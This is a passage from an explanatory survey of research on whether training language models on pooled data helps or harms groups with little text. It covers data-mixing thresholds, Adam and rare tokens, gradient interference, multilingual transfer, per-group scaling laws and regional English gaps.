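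Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack. They found that a model can learn almost nothing from a dataset until its share of the training mixture passes a threshold. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into educational web pages and trained models with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, the models recalled almost none of the facts. Above 30%, recall began to climb. Longer training did not help at a share of 20%, where recall remained near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

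Larger models can store rarer facts. Gu and colleagues estimated how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to memorise it, and found that doubling the number of parameters cut this frequency by about 55%. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts loss from model size and data mixture, using the same idea that a model divides its capacity among domains.

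A dialect is unlikely to show such a sharp threshold, because a minority's writing overlaps heavily with the majority's, whereas the invented biographies have nothing in common with the web pages. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be harder to see in varied real text, although each fact may still have its own threshold. The experiment is therefore most relevant to language specific to a group, such as local names and uncommon expressions.

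### Too little text

Even a model with unlimited capacity has to estimate a group's habits from examples. A counting model that estimates a choice between two words from n examples has an expected extra loss of roughly 1/(2n). If "a can of" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 900 times in A's text and 100 times in B's, estimating each group's choice separately would give an extra loss of about 0.0006 for A and 0.005 for B. Both are small, but most words and phrases are much rarer, so their extra losses are larger.

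*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) counted how often each token type occurred in a sample of 10 billion tokens from educational web pages. The 30 most common of the roughly 50,000 types made up a third of all occurrences, and the 49,059 rarest made up another third. A word that is rare in a small group's text, and that other people seldom write, is even rarer in the full training data. If the word occurs once per million tokens of the group's text and the group wrote 1% of the data, the group's text contributes one occurrence per hundred million training tokens.

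Developers can repeat the group's text, but this adds no new examples. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this problem for scarce text, such as that of a low-resource language, mixed with abundant generic text. In a training run of fixed length, giving the scarce text a larger share means repeating it more often. Developers therefore have to choose the share and the number of repetitions together, and the best choice depends on model size.

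### Slow learning of rare words

A model can have enough parameters and enough text and still be poor on rare material when training stops. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simplified problem in which every class of word has its own parameter. Under gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, the fraction of the initial error that remains after t steps is

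(1 − step size × share)ᵗ

With a step size of 1, the error on a class with a 90% share falls by nine-tenths in one step. The same reduction takes 22 steps for a class with a 10% share and about 2,300 for one with a 0.1% share. Larger steps don't fix this because they make training unstable on the common classes. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model this way, it made little or no progress on the rarest words.

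Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. In the same experiment, Adam made progress on both common and rare words. Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed why in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, using sign descent as a simplified stand-in for Adam. For word frequencies like those of real text, the number of steps needed for an accurate solution grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size with gradient descent, but only with the square root of vocabulary size with sign descent.

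However, Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter, not each group's contribution to it. If both groups' text affects the same parameter, as with the single probability of "soda", the group with more text still dominates the gradient before Adam rescales it.

Models trained with Adam still learn rare words later than common ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level for a long time, fell over a short period and then levelled off again. The fall came substantially later for low-frequency tokens. Rare tokens may also be harder to predict for other reasons, so frequency may not explain the whole delay, but a training run that stops early will leave more of them unlearned.

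Adam can even make a model settle on the wrong probability for a rare word. When the word appears, its gradient is suddenly large, so Adam divides the upward correction by a large number. Between appearances, the gradients are small, and Adam divides the downward corrections by smaller and smaller numbers. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that the word's probability can therefore settle below its true frequency, and that lowering the learning rate does not remove the bias. In a small artificial language model with a common Adam setting, rare tokens ended up with probabilities of about 7% of their true frequency on average. A setting that gives Adam a longer memory of past gradients almost eliminated the error. Kar expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens in large-scale pretraining, where each step uses millions of tokens, but many more tokens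 in fine-tuning, where batches are smaller.

Another common training technique, weight decay, steadily shrinks parameters towards zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay disproportionately harms predictions of rare tokens, and that the average training loss does not reveal this harm.

### Interference in shared parameters

Training on one group's text also affects how well the model performs for other groups, because all the text changes the same parameters. *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025) describes this problem in a model trained on mathematics, code and science, where a step that improves one domain can raise the loss on another if their gradients point in conflicting directions. The usual measure of conflict is the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when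 they are opposed.

Group shares determine who bears the cost. For two groups with gradients of equal length, a small training step changes group B's loss in proportion to

−(share of A × cosine similarity + share of B)

If A's share is 90% and B's is 10%, B's loss rises whenever the cosine similarity is below −0.11, while A's loss falls at any cosine similarity. Mild conflict can therefore make the model worse for the small group while it keeps improving for the large one.

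Research on multilingual models gives evidence of such conflicts. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) attributes negative interference, in which training on one language makes others worse, to conflicting gradients whose strength varies across the model's layers. A measurement over the whole model can miss these conflicts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a model on mathematics and question answering with reinforcement learning, and the overall cosine similarity between gradients stayed close to zero even though performance on mathematics later fell.

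Interference is often hard to distinguish from a shortage of capacity or text. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained models of one size on increasing numbers of languages. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% when the total amount of text grew with each language, and by 52% when the total was fixed. A shortage of text alone is unlikely to explain the decline, since performance fell even when each language added text. The study does not separate the other possible causes, which include fewer parameters per language, less training on each language and interference.

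Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, came closer to separating competition for capacity from interference between formats. They trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, recall in biographies fell to 18.8%, although the model answered almost all the questions correctly. A third model, trained on both formats with a separate vocabulary for each so that they could not share word representations, recalled 51.5%. Competition for capacity can explain the drop from 83.8% to 51.5%. The further drop to 18.8% suggests that the formats also interfered with each other through the shared vocabulary.

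Howe and Wingate also found that a model may fail to share what it learns between equivalent words. They gave ordinary English text up to eight duplicate vocabularies, so that the same word had a different token in each. Models trained on these copies learned more slowly and levelled off at a higher loss than models trained on one version, and the gap grew with the number of copies. The gap disappeared when the duplicate words started training with identical representations, so the networks were capable of the better solution, but training from a random start had not found it. A similar failure could affect a group whose spellings break into unfamiliar tokens, since the model might learn "talmbout" with little help from the examples of "talking about" in its training data. However, separate vocabularies are a deliberately extreme case, since dialects of English share most of their tokens.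 The largest models tested also had only about a billion parameters.

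## Does adding other people's text make a model worse for a group?

In principle, limited capacity, interference and slow learning can all make pooled training hurt a group. To test this, researchers can keep the group's own text fixed, add text from elsewhere and measure the model's loss on the group's text. They have run such experiments with topics, languages and hospitals in place of demographic groups. The added data helped in some experiments and hurt in others, depending mainly on how much data the group already had, how similar the added data was and how large the model was.

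### Restaurant reviews mixed with news

Oren and colleagues started with 500,000 sentences from Yelp, a site where customers review restaurants and other businesses, and added sentences from a large collection of news. Every mixture had the same number of review sentences, so the reviews' share fell only because they added more news. They trained a separate model on each mixture to minimise the average loss, then tested it on other Yelp sentences. All the models used the same vocabulary, so their perplexities are comparable.

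| Reviews' share of the training text | News sentences added | Approximate passes over each review | Perplexity on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 30 | 32 |
| 70% | 214,000 | 21 | Lower than with reviews alone |
| 40% | 750,000 | 12 | Large increases below this share |
| 10% | 4.5 million | 3 | 43 |

Adding a little news therefore helped, presumably because news and reviews share most of their grammar and vocabulary, but adding a lot hurt performance. Perplexity also rose quickly on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which none of these models had trained on, as the Yelp share fell from 70% to 10%.

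The harm was uneven within the reviews. Oren and colleagues compared the ordinary model at a 10% share with one trained by topic CVaR, their proposed remedy, which gives extra weight to poorly predicted topics. The ordinary model did better on review sentences that could have come from a news story, such as those about accidents and addresses, but worse on typical review sentences, such as "it tastes the way food should taste!" If the same happens with groups of people, a pooled model will be worst on a group's most distinctive writing, and the group's average loss will partly hide this.

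### Less training on the reviews

Less training on the reviews could explain the rise from 32 to 43, even if the news did no harm in itself. Every model trained for 30,000 steps of 500 sentences, or 15 million sentences in total. The model trained only on reviews therefore went through its 500,000 sentences about 30 times. (The paper reports 100, which does not fit its other numbers.) At a 10% share, only 1.5 million of the 15 million sentences were from reviews, so the model went through the same 500,000 review sentences about three times.

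Two further runs, which Oren and colleagues do not report, could separate these effects. One would train on reviews alone for only 3,000 steps, which also gives three passes. If perplexity were still close to 43, the lost training time would explain the whole rise. The other would train on the 10% mixture for 300,000 steps, which restores the 30 passes.

Oren and colleagues tried early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model from the point in training when it did best on held-out reviews, but this barely improved the result. Early stopping can only help a model that gets worse on reviews as training goes on, and the model trained on 10% reviews may have had too little training on reviews throughout. The learning rate and number of steps could also have favoured the reviews-only model, since Oren and colleagues chose them by training and testing on reviews alone. Topic CVaR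 lowered perplexity at the 10% share by 5.5 points, but this doesn't show why the mixed model did worse, because extra weight on the reviews would help whether the news had interfered with learning from them or had only taken up training time.

The missing group label could explain part of the rise. By the ln(1/share) bound, it could explain the whole rise only if sentences averaged fewer than eight tokens. If they averaged 15 tokens, it could explain about half, raising perplexity from 32 to 37 at most. The paper does not include this calculation or give the average sentence length.

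The experiment is still good evidence that a developer who uses 90% of a fixed training budget on news will get a worse model of reviews than one who uses it all on reviews. Experiments with languages give better evidence on whether the news would still do harm if training on the reviews were not reduced.

### Adding other languages

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models to find out how adding text in other languages affects a model's predictions in one target language. They gave each model between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of the target language, and gave some models another 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. The models with added text made one pass over it and otherwise trained the same way as those without it, so the added text did not displace any training on the target language. Each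 target language kept its own tokenizer throughout.

They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect. For their largest models, which had about 45 million parameters, and with added languages similar to the target, the results include these:

| Target-language text | Text added from other languages | Target language's share | Equivalent change in target-language text |
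|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 1% | 33% more |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 0.1% | 22% more |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 50% | 63% less |

A language with 1% of the text gained from the other text, while a language with half of the text lost heavily. A small share is therefore not enough to make pooling harmful, and the amount of text in the language mattered more. A model trained on only a million tokens of a language has much left to learn about it, and can learn some of that from other languages. A model trained on a billion tokens can learn most of the same things from the language itself, so the other languages help less but still take up some of its parameters.

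The smallest models clearly show the effect of limited capacity. With a million tokens of the target language, adding other languages helped them only as much as 12% more target-language text would have. With a billion, it hurt them as much as removing 88% of that text. With 10 million, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt all but the largest models. Chang and colleagues expect even larger models to be less affected, but they did not train any.

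When the target language had a million tokens of text, adding ten similar languages helped as much as adding 33% more target-language text, compared with 22% for ten dissimilar languages. Similarity in sentence structure accounted for most of the difference that the researchers could explain, and shared vocabulary added little. But when the target language already had plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, which surprised the researchers. Dialects of English are far more alike than most pairs of languages, so a group with little text should gain more from the rest of the pool than these languages did, though a group with plenty of text might not.

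### Whether it matters which text is added

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* that a model's loss on a language family depends on that family's share of the training data and not on which other families make up the rest. They trained over 100 models on 23 languages from five families. In one test, they fixed the share of Romance languages, such as Spanish and French, at 20% or 50% and varied the split of the remainder between Germanic and Slavic languages. The loss on Romance text hardly changed.

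Languages within one family did affect each other. When He and colleagues split the Indic languages into two sets, the loss on one set fell as the other's share of the training data rose. Varieties of English are more like languages within one family than like separate families, so training on text from groups who write one variety will probably help the model somewhat with groups who write another.

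He and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so a language family with a smaller share also had less text. Higher loss at a smaller share is therefore not evidence that text from the other families did harm. However, they fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size, total tokens and share, and it can be used to hold one family's text constant while adding text from others, a comparison they do not report. For a model with 397 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens of one family, adding 50 billion tokens from other families raises the predicted loss for each of the five families, by between 1.6% (Germanic) and 4.1% (Sino-Tibetan, which consisted only of Chinese). Errors in the fitted formula could explain part of these small increases, but their direction agrees with what Chang and colleagues found for languages that already have a lot of text.

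Later work disputes the claim that text from other language families makes no difference. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) describes two models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text but with different mixtures of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Their losses on Chinese differed clearly, although the three languages belong to different families. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and compared formulas for predicting loss on mixtures not used to fit them. The formula of He and colleagues explained 70% of the variation in loss, while one that gave separate weights to particular other languages explained 82%.

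Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps or hinders another. They trained a model on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on only one of them. Only half of the first model's tokens were in that language, so if it needed exactly twice as many, the other language had no effect. Needing fewer means the other language helped (positive transfer), and needing more means it hindered (interference). They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

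Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped each other. On average, though, languages interfered with each other, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, where zero means no effect. One language's effect on another poorly predicted the reverse effect, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs, although closely related languages such as French and Spanish had similar effects on each other. How much a majority's text helps a minority therefore cannot be inferred from how the minority's text affects the majority.

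When models were trained on many languages, text in one language improved performance on others, but the languages also competed for the model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss on any of them by making the model 1.4 times as large, even with 32% less text in each language. English lost the most from multilingual training, and the researchers infer that English gains less from other languages than those languages gain from English. Their multilingual mixture also gave English only 5% of the text, far below its share of the web. The group with the most text of its own may therefore be the worst affected when pooling does harm.

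### Adding other hospitals' patients

Medical researchers have asked the same question because one hospital often has too few patients to train a good model. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted which intensive-care patients would die. They trained a model on 1,500 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, added 1,500 from another, and tested it on other patients from the first. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Adding patients from the hospital numbered 443 in the database raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

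The choice of source mattered as much as the amount of data. At hospital 199, the AUC was 0.842 with all the hospital's own data. Adding patients from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised it to 0.855, while adding patients from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Shen and colleagues judged similarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart. Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. This is a reason for caution in using demographic labels to decide whose data to pool, since two groups with different labels may have similar data.

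Adding other hospitals' data had erratic effects on demographic subgroups within a hospital. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups from 33 percentage points to 5. At hospital 199, the same strategy widened the gap from 20 points to 45. Each test set had only 400 patients, and Shen and colleagues think small samples probably caused the widening.

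In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays to test 108 combinations of hospital data and diagnosis. They trained one classifier on one hospital's images and another on two hospitals' images, then tested each on both hospitals. For each classifier, they recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 43% of the combinations, although it made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of images the same, the figure fell in 51% of the combinations.

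The researchers think the classifier learned to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A classifier that can tell the collections apart can improve its average accuracy by diagnosing pneumonia more readily in images from the first, but it then misses more cases in the second. In 37 of the 47 combinations where the worst accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

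This mechanism probably matters less for next-word prediction. Recognising a writer's dialect helps a model predict the writer's next word, whereas recognising the hospital doesn't help it tell sick patients from healthy ones within that hospital. An ideal mixture would also infer the group from the text. The shortcut is a greater risk when developers use a model to classify people's writing, for instance to detect toxic comments, because the model may learn to associate a dialect with a label. The worst-group figure also covers both hospitals, so a fall in it does not necessarily mean that the original hospital's patients were worse off. The hospital studies are therefore good evidence that more data can make a model worse, but little evidence of how large the effect would be in language modelling.

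### Tests with demographic groups

No published study appears to have compared a language model trained on everyone's text with one trained only on a demographic group's own text. The closest experiments vary something else.

Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had classified as African American-aligned or white-aligned. They assigned 1,000 crowd workers to ten of these systems, and each worker used one to help copy out ten tweets from one of the two collections. Workers copying African American-aligned tweets were more satisfied with systems trained by a distributionally robust method than with systems trained to minimize average loss. The experiment compared two ways of training on pooled text, so it did not test whether including the white-aligned tweets made the systems worse for African American English. The workers were also copying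 other people's tweets, so their satisfaction may differ from that of African American English speakers writing their own.

King and Cook (2020), in *Evaluating Approaches to Personalizing Language Models*, compared pooled text with a writer's own text, but for individuals rather than groups. They trained a pooled model on 116 million tokens from 19,290 bloggers and tested it on ten others, with between 226,000 and 446,000 tokens each. Models trained only on one blogger's text predicted that blogger's other posts much worse than the pooled model did. But once 10,000 tokens of the blogger's text were available, averaging the two models' predictions worked better than using the pooled model alone. Pooling was therefore a large net benefit for these writers, but their own text still added useful information that the pooled model lacked.

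King and Cook also adapted the pooled model with up to 100,000 tokens from other bloggers of the same age and gender, but this worked less well than adapting it with the person's own text. Some groups were large enough to compare the pooled model with one trained only on the group's text (2,380 of the bloggers were 17-year-old males), but their demographic experiments used the group's text only to adjust the pooled model. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) reports perplexity separately for groups defined by age, gender, religion and location. It compares models with and without the writer's demographic details, so it doesn't measure the effect of pooling either.

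The tweet collections of Blodgett and colleagues would be enough for a direct test. If the two collections were pooled, the African American-aligned tweets would make up about 10% of the pool, the same share as the reviews in the most diluted mixture of Oren and colleagues. Researchers could train one model on the African American-aligned tweets alone and another on the whole pool, with the same number of passes over the African American-aligned tweets. They would then compare the two models on held-out African American-aligned tweets.

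The language experiments suggest that the pooled model would do better unless it was very small, because the 830,000 African American-aligned tweets are not much text and both collections are in English. But the collections probably exaggerate the difference between Black and white users' writing, which would reduce positive transfer. Tweets are also short, so the pooled model would have little text from which to infer the dialect. Training a third model on the same pool, with a label for each tweet's collection, would show how much of any harm came from the missing label.

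## How a group's share of the data and the size of the model change its loss

The language experiments suggest that the effect of pooling depends more on how much text a group has than on its share of the total. Researchers can quantify this kind of relationship with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of data, the number of parameters or both. They train many models and fit the formula to the models' losses. Most scaling laws predict average loss, but a few predict each group's loss.

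### A scaling law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed this law for the loss on a group g:

loss ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, while p and q are the same for every group in the basic version. Adding data from any group shrinks the shared term, which contains n, but only the group's own data shrinks the group-specific term, which contains n_g. No amount of data reduces the floor, δ, which for a language model would include the unpredictability of the group's own writing.

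Rolf and colleagues derive the two data terms for a simple case in which features affect an outcome in the same way for two groups, but one group's outcomes are all higher by a constant. Examples from both groups help estimate the effect of the features, but only a group's own examples help estimate its constant. In language, the shared part might be the grammar common to all English speakers, and the group-specific part words such as "finna".

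Suppose groups A and B both have σ² = 20, τ² = 20, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 2, with data counted in documents and loss in nats per token. With 9,000 documents from A and 1,000 from B, the loss on B is 20/√1,000 + 20/√10,000 + 2 = 0.63 + 0.20 + 2 = 2.83.

| Documents from A | Documents from B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 3.26 | – |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.83 | 0.42 |
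| 99,000 | 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.70 | 0.57 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0 |

Adding 90,000 documents from A lowers B's loss from 2.83 to 2.70, but the gap between the groups grows from 0.42 to 0.57 because A's loss falls more. Someone who measured only the gap might conclude that the extra text had hurt B. No amount of extra text from A could bring B's loss below 2.63. Collecting ten times as much text from both groups helps B far more, even though B's share stays at 10%.

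Under this law, pooling data across groups can never hurt a group. When a model is trained only on B's text, n equals n_g. Adding other groups' text lowers the shared term by τ² × (n_g^(−q) − n^(−q)) and leaves the group-specific term and the floor unchanged. This reduction cannot be negative because n is at least n_g. The law can therefore describe a group with too little data, but not interference or competition for capacity.

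Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in a collection of skin images from several medical studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images showed benign lesions. They trained a classifier to recognise malignant lesions and tested it on images from the other studies. Its AUC, the measure also used in the hospital experiments, was 0.890 with SONIC in the training data and 0.905 without it.

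They suggest replacing the single total n with a separate term for each of the other groups. Researchers have since built such laws for languages, including one by Longpre and colleagues. Another, *ShapleyLaw*, explained at least 99% of the variation in loss on Chinese, Spanish and Japanese in data mixtures not used to fit it. Neither law covers groups of writers within one language.

Rolf and colleagues fitted their own law to five datasets, allowing p and q to vary by group, and found that the usefulness of other groups' data varied widely. In photographs of animals and vehicles, the shared term was close to zero, so only a group's own images helped. The shared term mattered much more in book reviews, where the model predicted the reviewer's star rating from the text. For predicting ratings of history books, the fitted law implies that a review of a fantasy novel was nearly as useful as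 another history review. Increasing the total from 25,000 to 50,000 reviews, with the number of history reviews held constant, cuts the average error on history reviews by 0.033 stars. Increasing the number of history reviews from 5,000 to 25,000, with the total fixed at 50,000, cuts it by only 0.0015 stars.

These estimates are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally. They fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose the mixture for a larger sample. On average, this mixture gave a lower loss on the worse-served genre than equal or population shares did. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A developer forecasting a dialect's loss from a few small training runs could face the same problem.

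### New data or extra weight

When all groups have the same σ and p, the law implies that developers should collect more data from small groups than their share of the population, even if they care only about average loss. The best share for a group is proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

In the example above, if B makes up 10% of the population, average loss across the population is lowest when B makes up 19% of the training data. With 10,000 documents in total, raising B's share from 10% to 19% lowers B's loss from 2.83 to 2.66, raises A's from 2.41 to 2.42, and lowers the average from 2.453 to 2.446. B benefits more from each new document because it has so few. A developer who wants low average loss may therefore choose to give a minority more than its population share of the data, although training on average loss can still favour the majority once the data is in place.

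Rolf and colleagues tested how much the composition of the data matters by varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average loss barely changed, although the losses of individual groups could change considerably. The average rose sharply when a group almost disappeared from the data, which for the photographs happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

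Rolf and colleagues also tested two ways of giving extra weight to groups with little data: importance weighting, which weights each group to match its share of the population, and group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss. On the image tasks, both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and group DRO helped more than importance weighting. Neither helped as much as a better mixture of training data. On the other datasets, they tried only importance weighting. It had little effect on predictions of income and course completion, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

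Giving a group's text extra weight, like repeating it, adds no new examples. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only 100 of 10,000 training examples. Importance weighting counts each of its examples ten times, but an average over those 100 examples is just as noisy as before. With 1,000 different examples, the noise would be about a third as large. Including each example's group as an input can also hurt performance when a group is small. In some experiments, the loss on scarce groups rose more steeply with this input, probably because the model had too few examples to learn anything specific to the group.

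### When the mixture makes little difference

For some groups, changing their share of the training data hardly changes the model's accuracy on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which groups these are. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits, then fine-tuned each classifier on 11 datasets of equal size, with a group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin image model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

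The usual explanations did not account for these differences. A larger share of the data did not reliably help groups that were rare in the original training data or groups on which the original model was inaccurate. Differences in the groups' mix of labels, such as healthy and sick, did not predict the gains either.

Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of a group's share of the data on its loss depends on latent separability, which is how differently the model represents two groups internally. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses those numbers to produce the output. If two groups' representations overlap almost completely, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other. If they are far apart, the model needs examples from both.

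They measured separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They compared the groups separately for each correct label, so that a difference in how many patients were sick, for instance, would not count. They also proved a bound for two classifiers that use the same representations but learned from different mixtures:

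change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

If the distance is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, a group's accuracy can change by at most 11 points. The bound is loose, so a large distance does not guarantee that the mixture will matter.

The coloured digits show the idea most clearly. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and a model trained only on green digits did about as well on red ones. But the model has to recognise the digit itself, and its accuracy on digits above five dropped sharply when fine-tuning included few of them. The distance between high and low digits was 0.17, about twice that between red and green ones.

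In the real datasets, groups with greater separation were also more sensitive to their share of the data. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues trained the whole model instead of only its last layer. Penalising separation during the original training reduced it by about 13% and also reduced sensitivity to the mixture, which was already small. When the researchers fine-tuned two large models for reading chest X-rays, balancing the data by sex or race changed little, but balancing it by type of image improved accuracy by two to three percentage points.

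Balancing demographic groups may matter more for language models than for X-ray models, because a writer's dialect changes the words a language model has to predict, while a patient's race may have little effect on how a disease looks in an X-ray. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gave nine instruction-tuned models the same problems in standard American English and in AAE. A simple classifier could tell which dialect a problem was in at least 99% of the time from the model's internal state just before it answered. For two equally common groups, 99% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.98, so the bound of Alloula and colleagues places no limit on how much the training mixture could matter for these dialects.

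Yang also found that a problem in one dialect provides a surprisingly weak training signal for the same problem in the other. In nine base models, not yet trained as assistants, the gradients from the two versions of a problem were less alike than the gradients from two unrelated documents in standard English. This suggests that AAE text has a large group-specific term, which only more AAE text would reduce. It doesn't show that standard English harms AAE, which would require the gradients to point in opposing directions. The theory of latent separability is also untested on next-word prediction, because Alloula and colleagues tested it only on tasks with two labels.

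### Larger models and African American English

The law of Rolf and colleagues has no term for model size, although in the language experiments, pooling harmed small models most. Larger models did not close the gap between groups when DeepMind tested its Gopher models, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, in 2021 on the tweets from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets than on the white-aligned ones at every size, and it fell at roughly the same rate for both as the models grew.

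"The same rate" here means the same proportional change. If perplexities of 100 and 60 both halve, the gap in perplexity also halves, from 40 to 20, but their ratio is unchanged, so the gap in loss stays at 0.51 nats per token.

Part of this constant difference may arise because the African American-aligned tweets are harder for any model to predict. Better models could remove only the rest of the difference, and the Gopher comparison does not show how large that remainder is.

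### Regional Englishes

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scale more systematically in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora: the CommonPile, which includes a lot of academic and legal text, and two web collections, DCLM Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Each training run used between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At each level of compute, they trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. They then used the best model at each level to trace how loss falls as compute grows.

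They then compared how quickly loss falls on different groups' text. If loss on each region's English follows a power law, the ratio between two regions does too:

region's loss ÷ US loss = initial ratio × (compute ÷ initial compute)^(−relative exponent)

The initial ratio gives the gap at the smallest compute budget, and the relative exponent determines how the gap changes from there. Suppose a region's loss starts 3% above that of the United States and the relative exponent is −0.0035. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the ratio of the two losses is 1.03 × 100^0.0035, or 1.047. Both losses have fallen, but the gap has grown from 3% to 4.7%.

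Held and colleagues tested the models on the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country, collected in a consistent way. Every region's loss, measured in bits per byte, fell as compute increased. The gaps with the United States moved in different directions:

| Region | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
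| Singapore | Roughly unchanged (narrows by 0 to 0.1 points) |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

The ranges cover the three training corpora, so each trend appeared with all three. The trends are slow, and Sri Lanka's gap would grow by at most 1.8 points from the smallest budget to the largest.

Slow trends can still change which region the model serves worst. With DCLM Baseline, Canada starts behind Sri Lanka and overtakes it at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. With the CommonPile, according to Held and colleagues, Singapore overtakes Nigeria at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and at 10²⁰ Singapore is about 2% behind the United States and Nigeria about 5%. These figures are inconsistent, because at the rates in the table, two regions that were level at 6 × 10¹⁹ would be only about 0.2 points apart at 10²⁰. Either the crossing point or the size of the later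 gap must be wrong, but the general trend for each region does not depend on them.

Across ten regions, the gap tended to narrow faster, or widen more slowly, where more English speakers were online when the corpus was collected. The correlation was 0.82 for two training corpora and 0.84 for the third. A tenfold larger online population was associated with a 0.3 to 0.4 point improvement in the trend. Held and colleagues take this as support for Rolf and colleagues' view that a group's representation in the training data affects how quickly its loss improves.

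The correlation is strong but is based on only about ten regions, so a value of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The three results are also not fully independent, because they use the same regions, test texts and population figures. Online population is only a proxy for the amount of training text from each region, and it may also be correlated with other things, such as how similar a country's written English is to American English.

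Dunn and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a country's population and a model's perplexity on tweets from there. This is compatible with the results of Held and colleagues, who found that online population was related to how the gap changed with scale but had no clear relationship to the initial gap. A study that tests only one model size, or a few similar sizes, could easily miss the effect.

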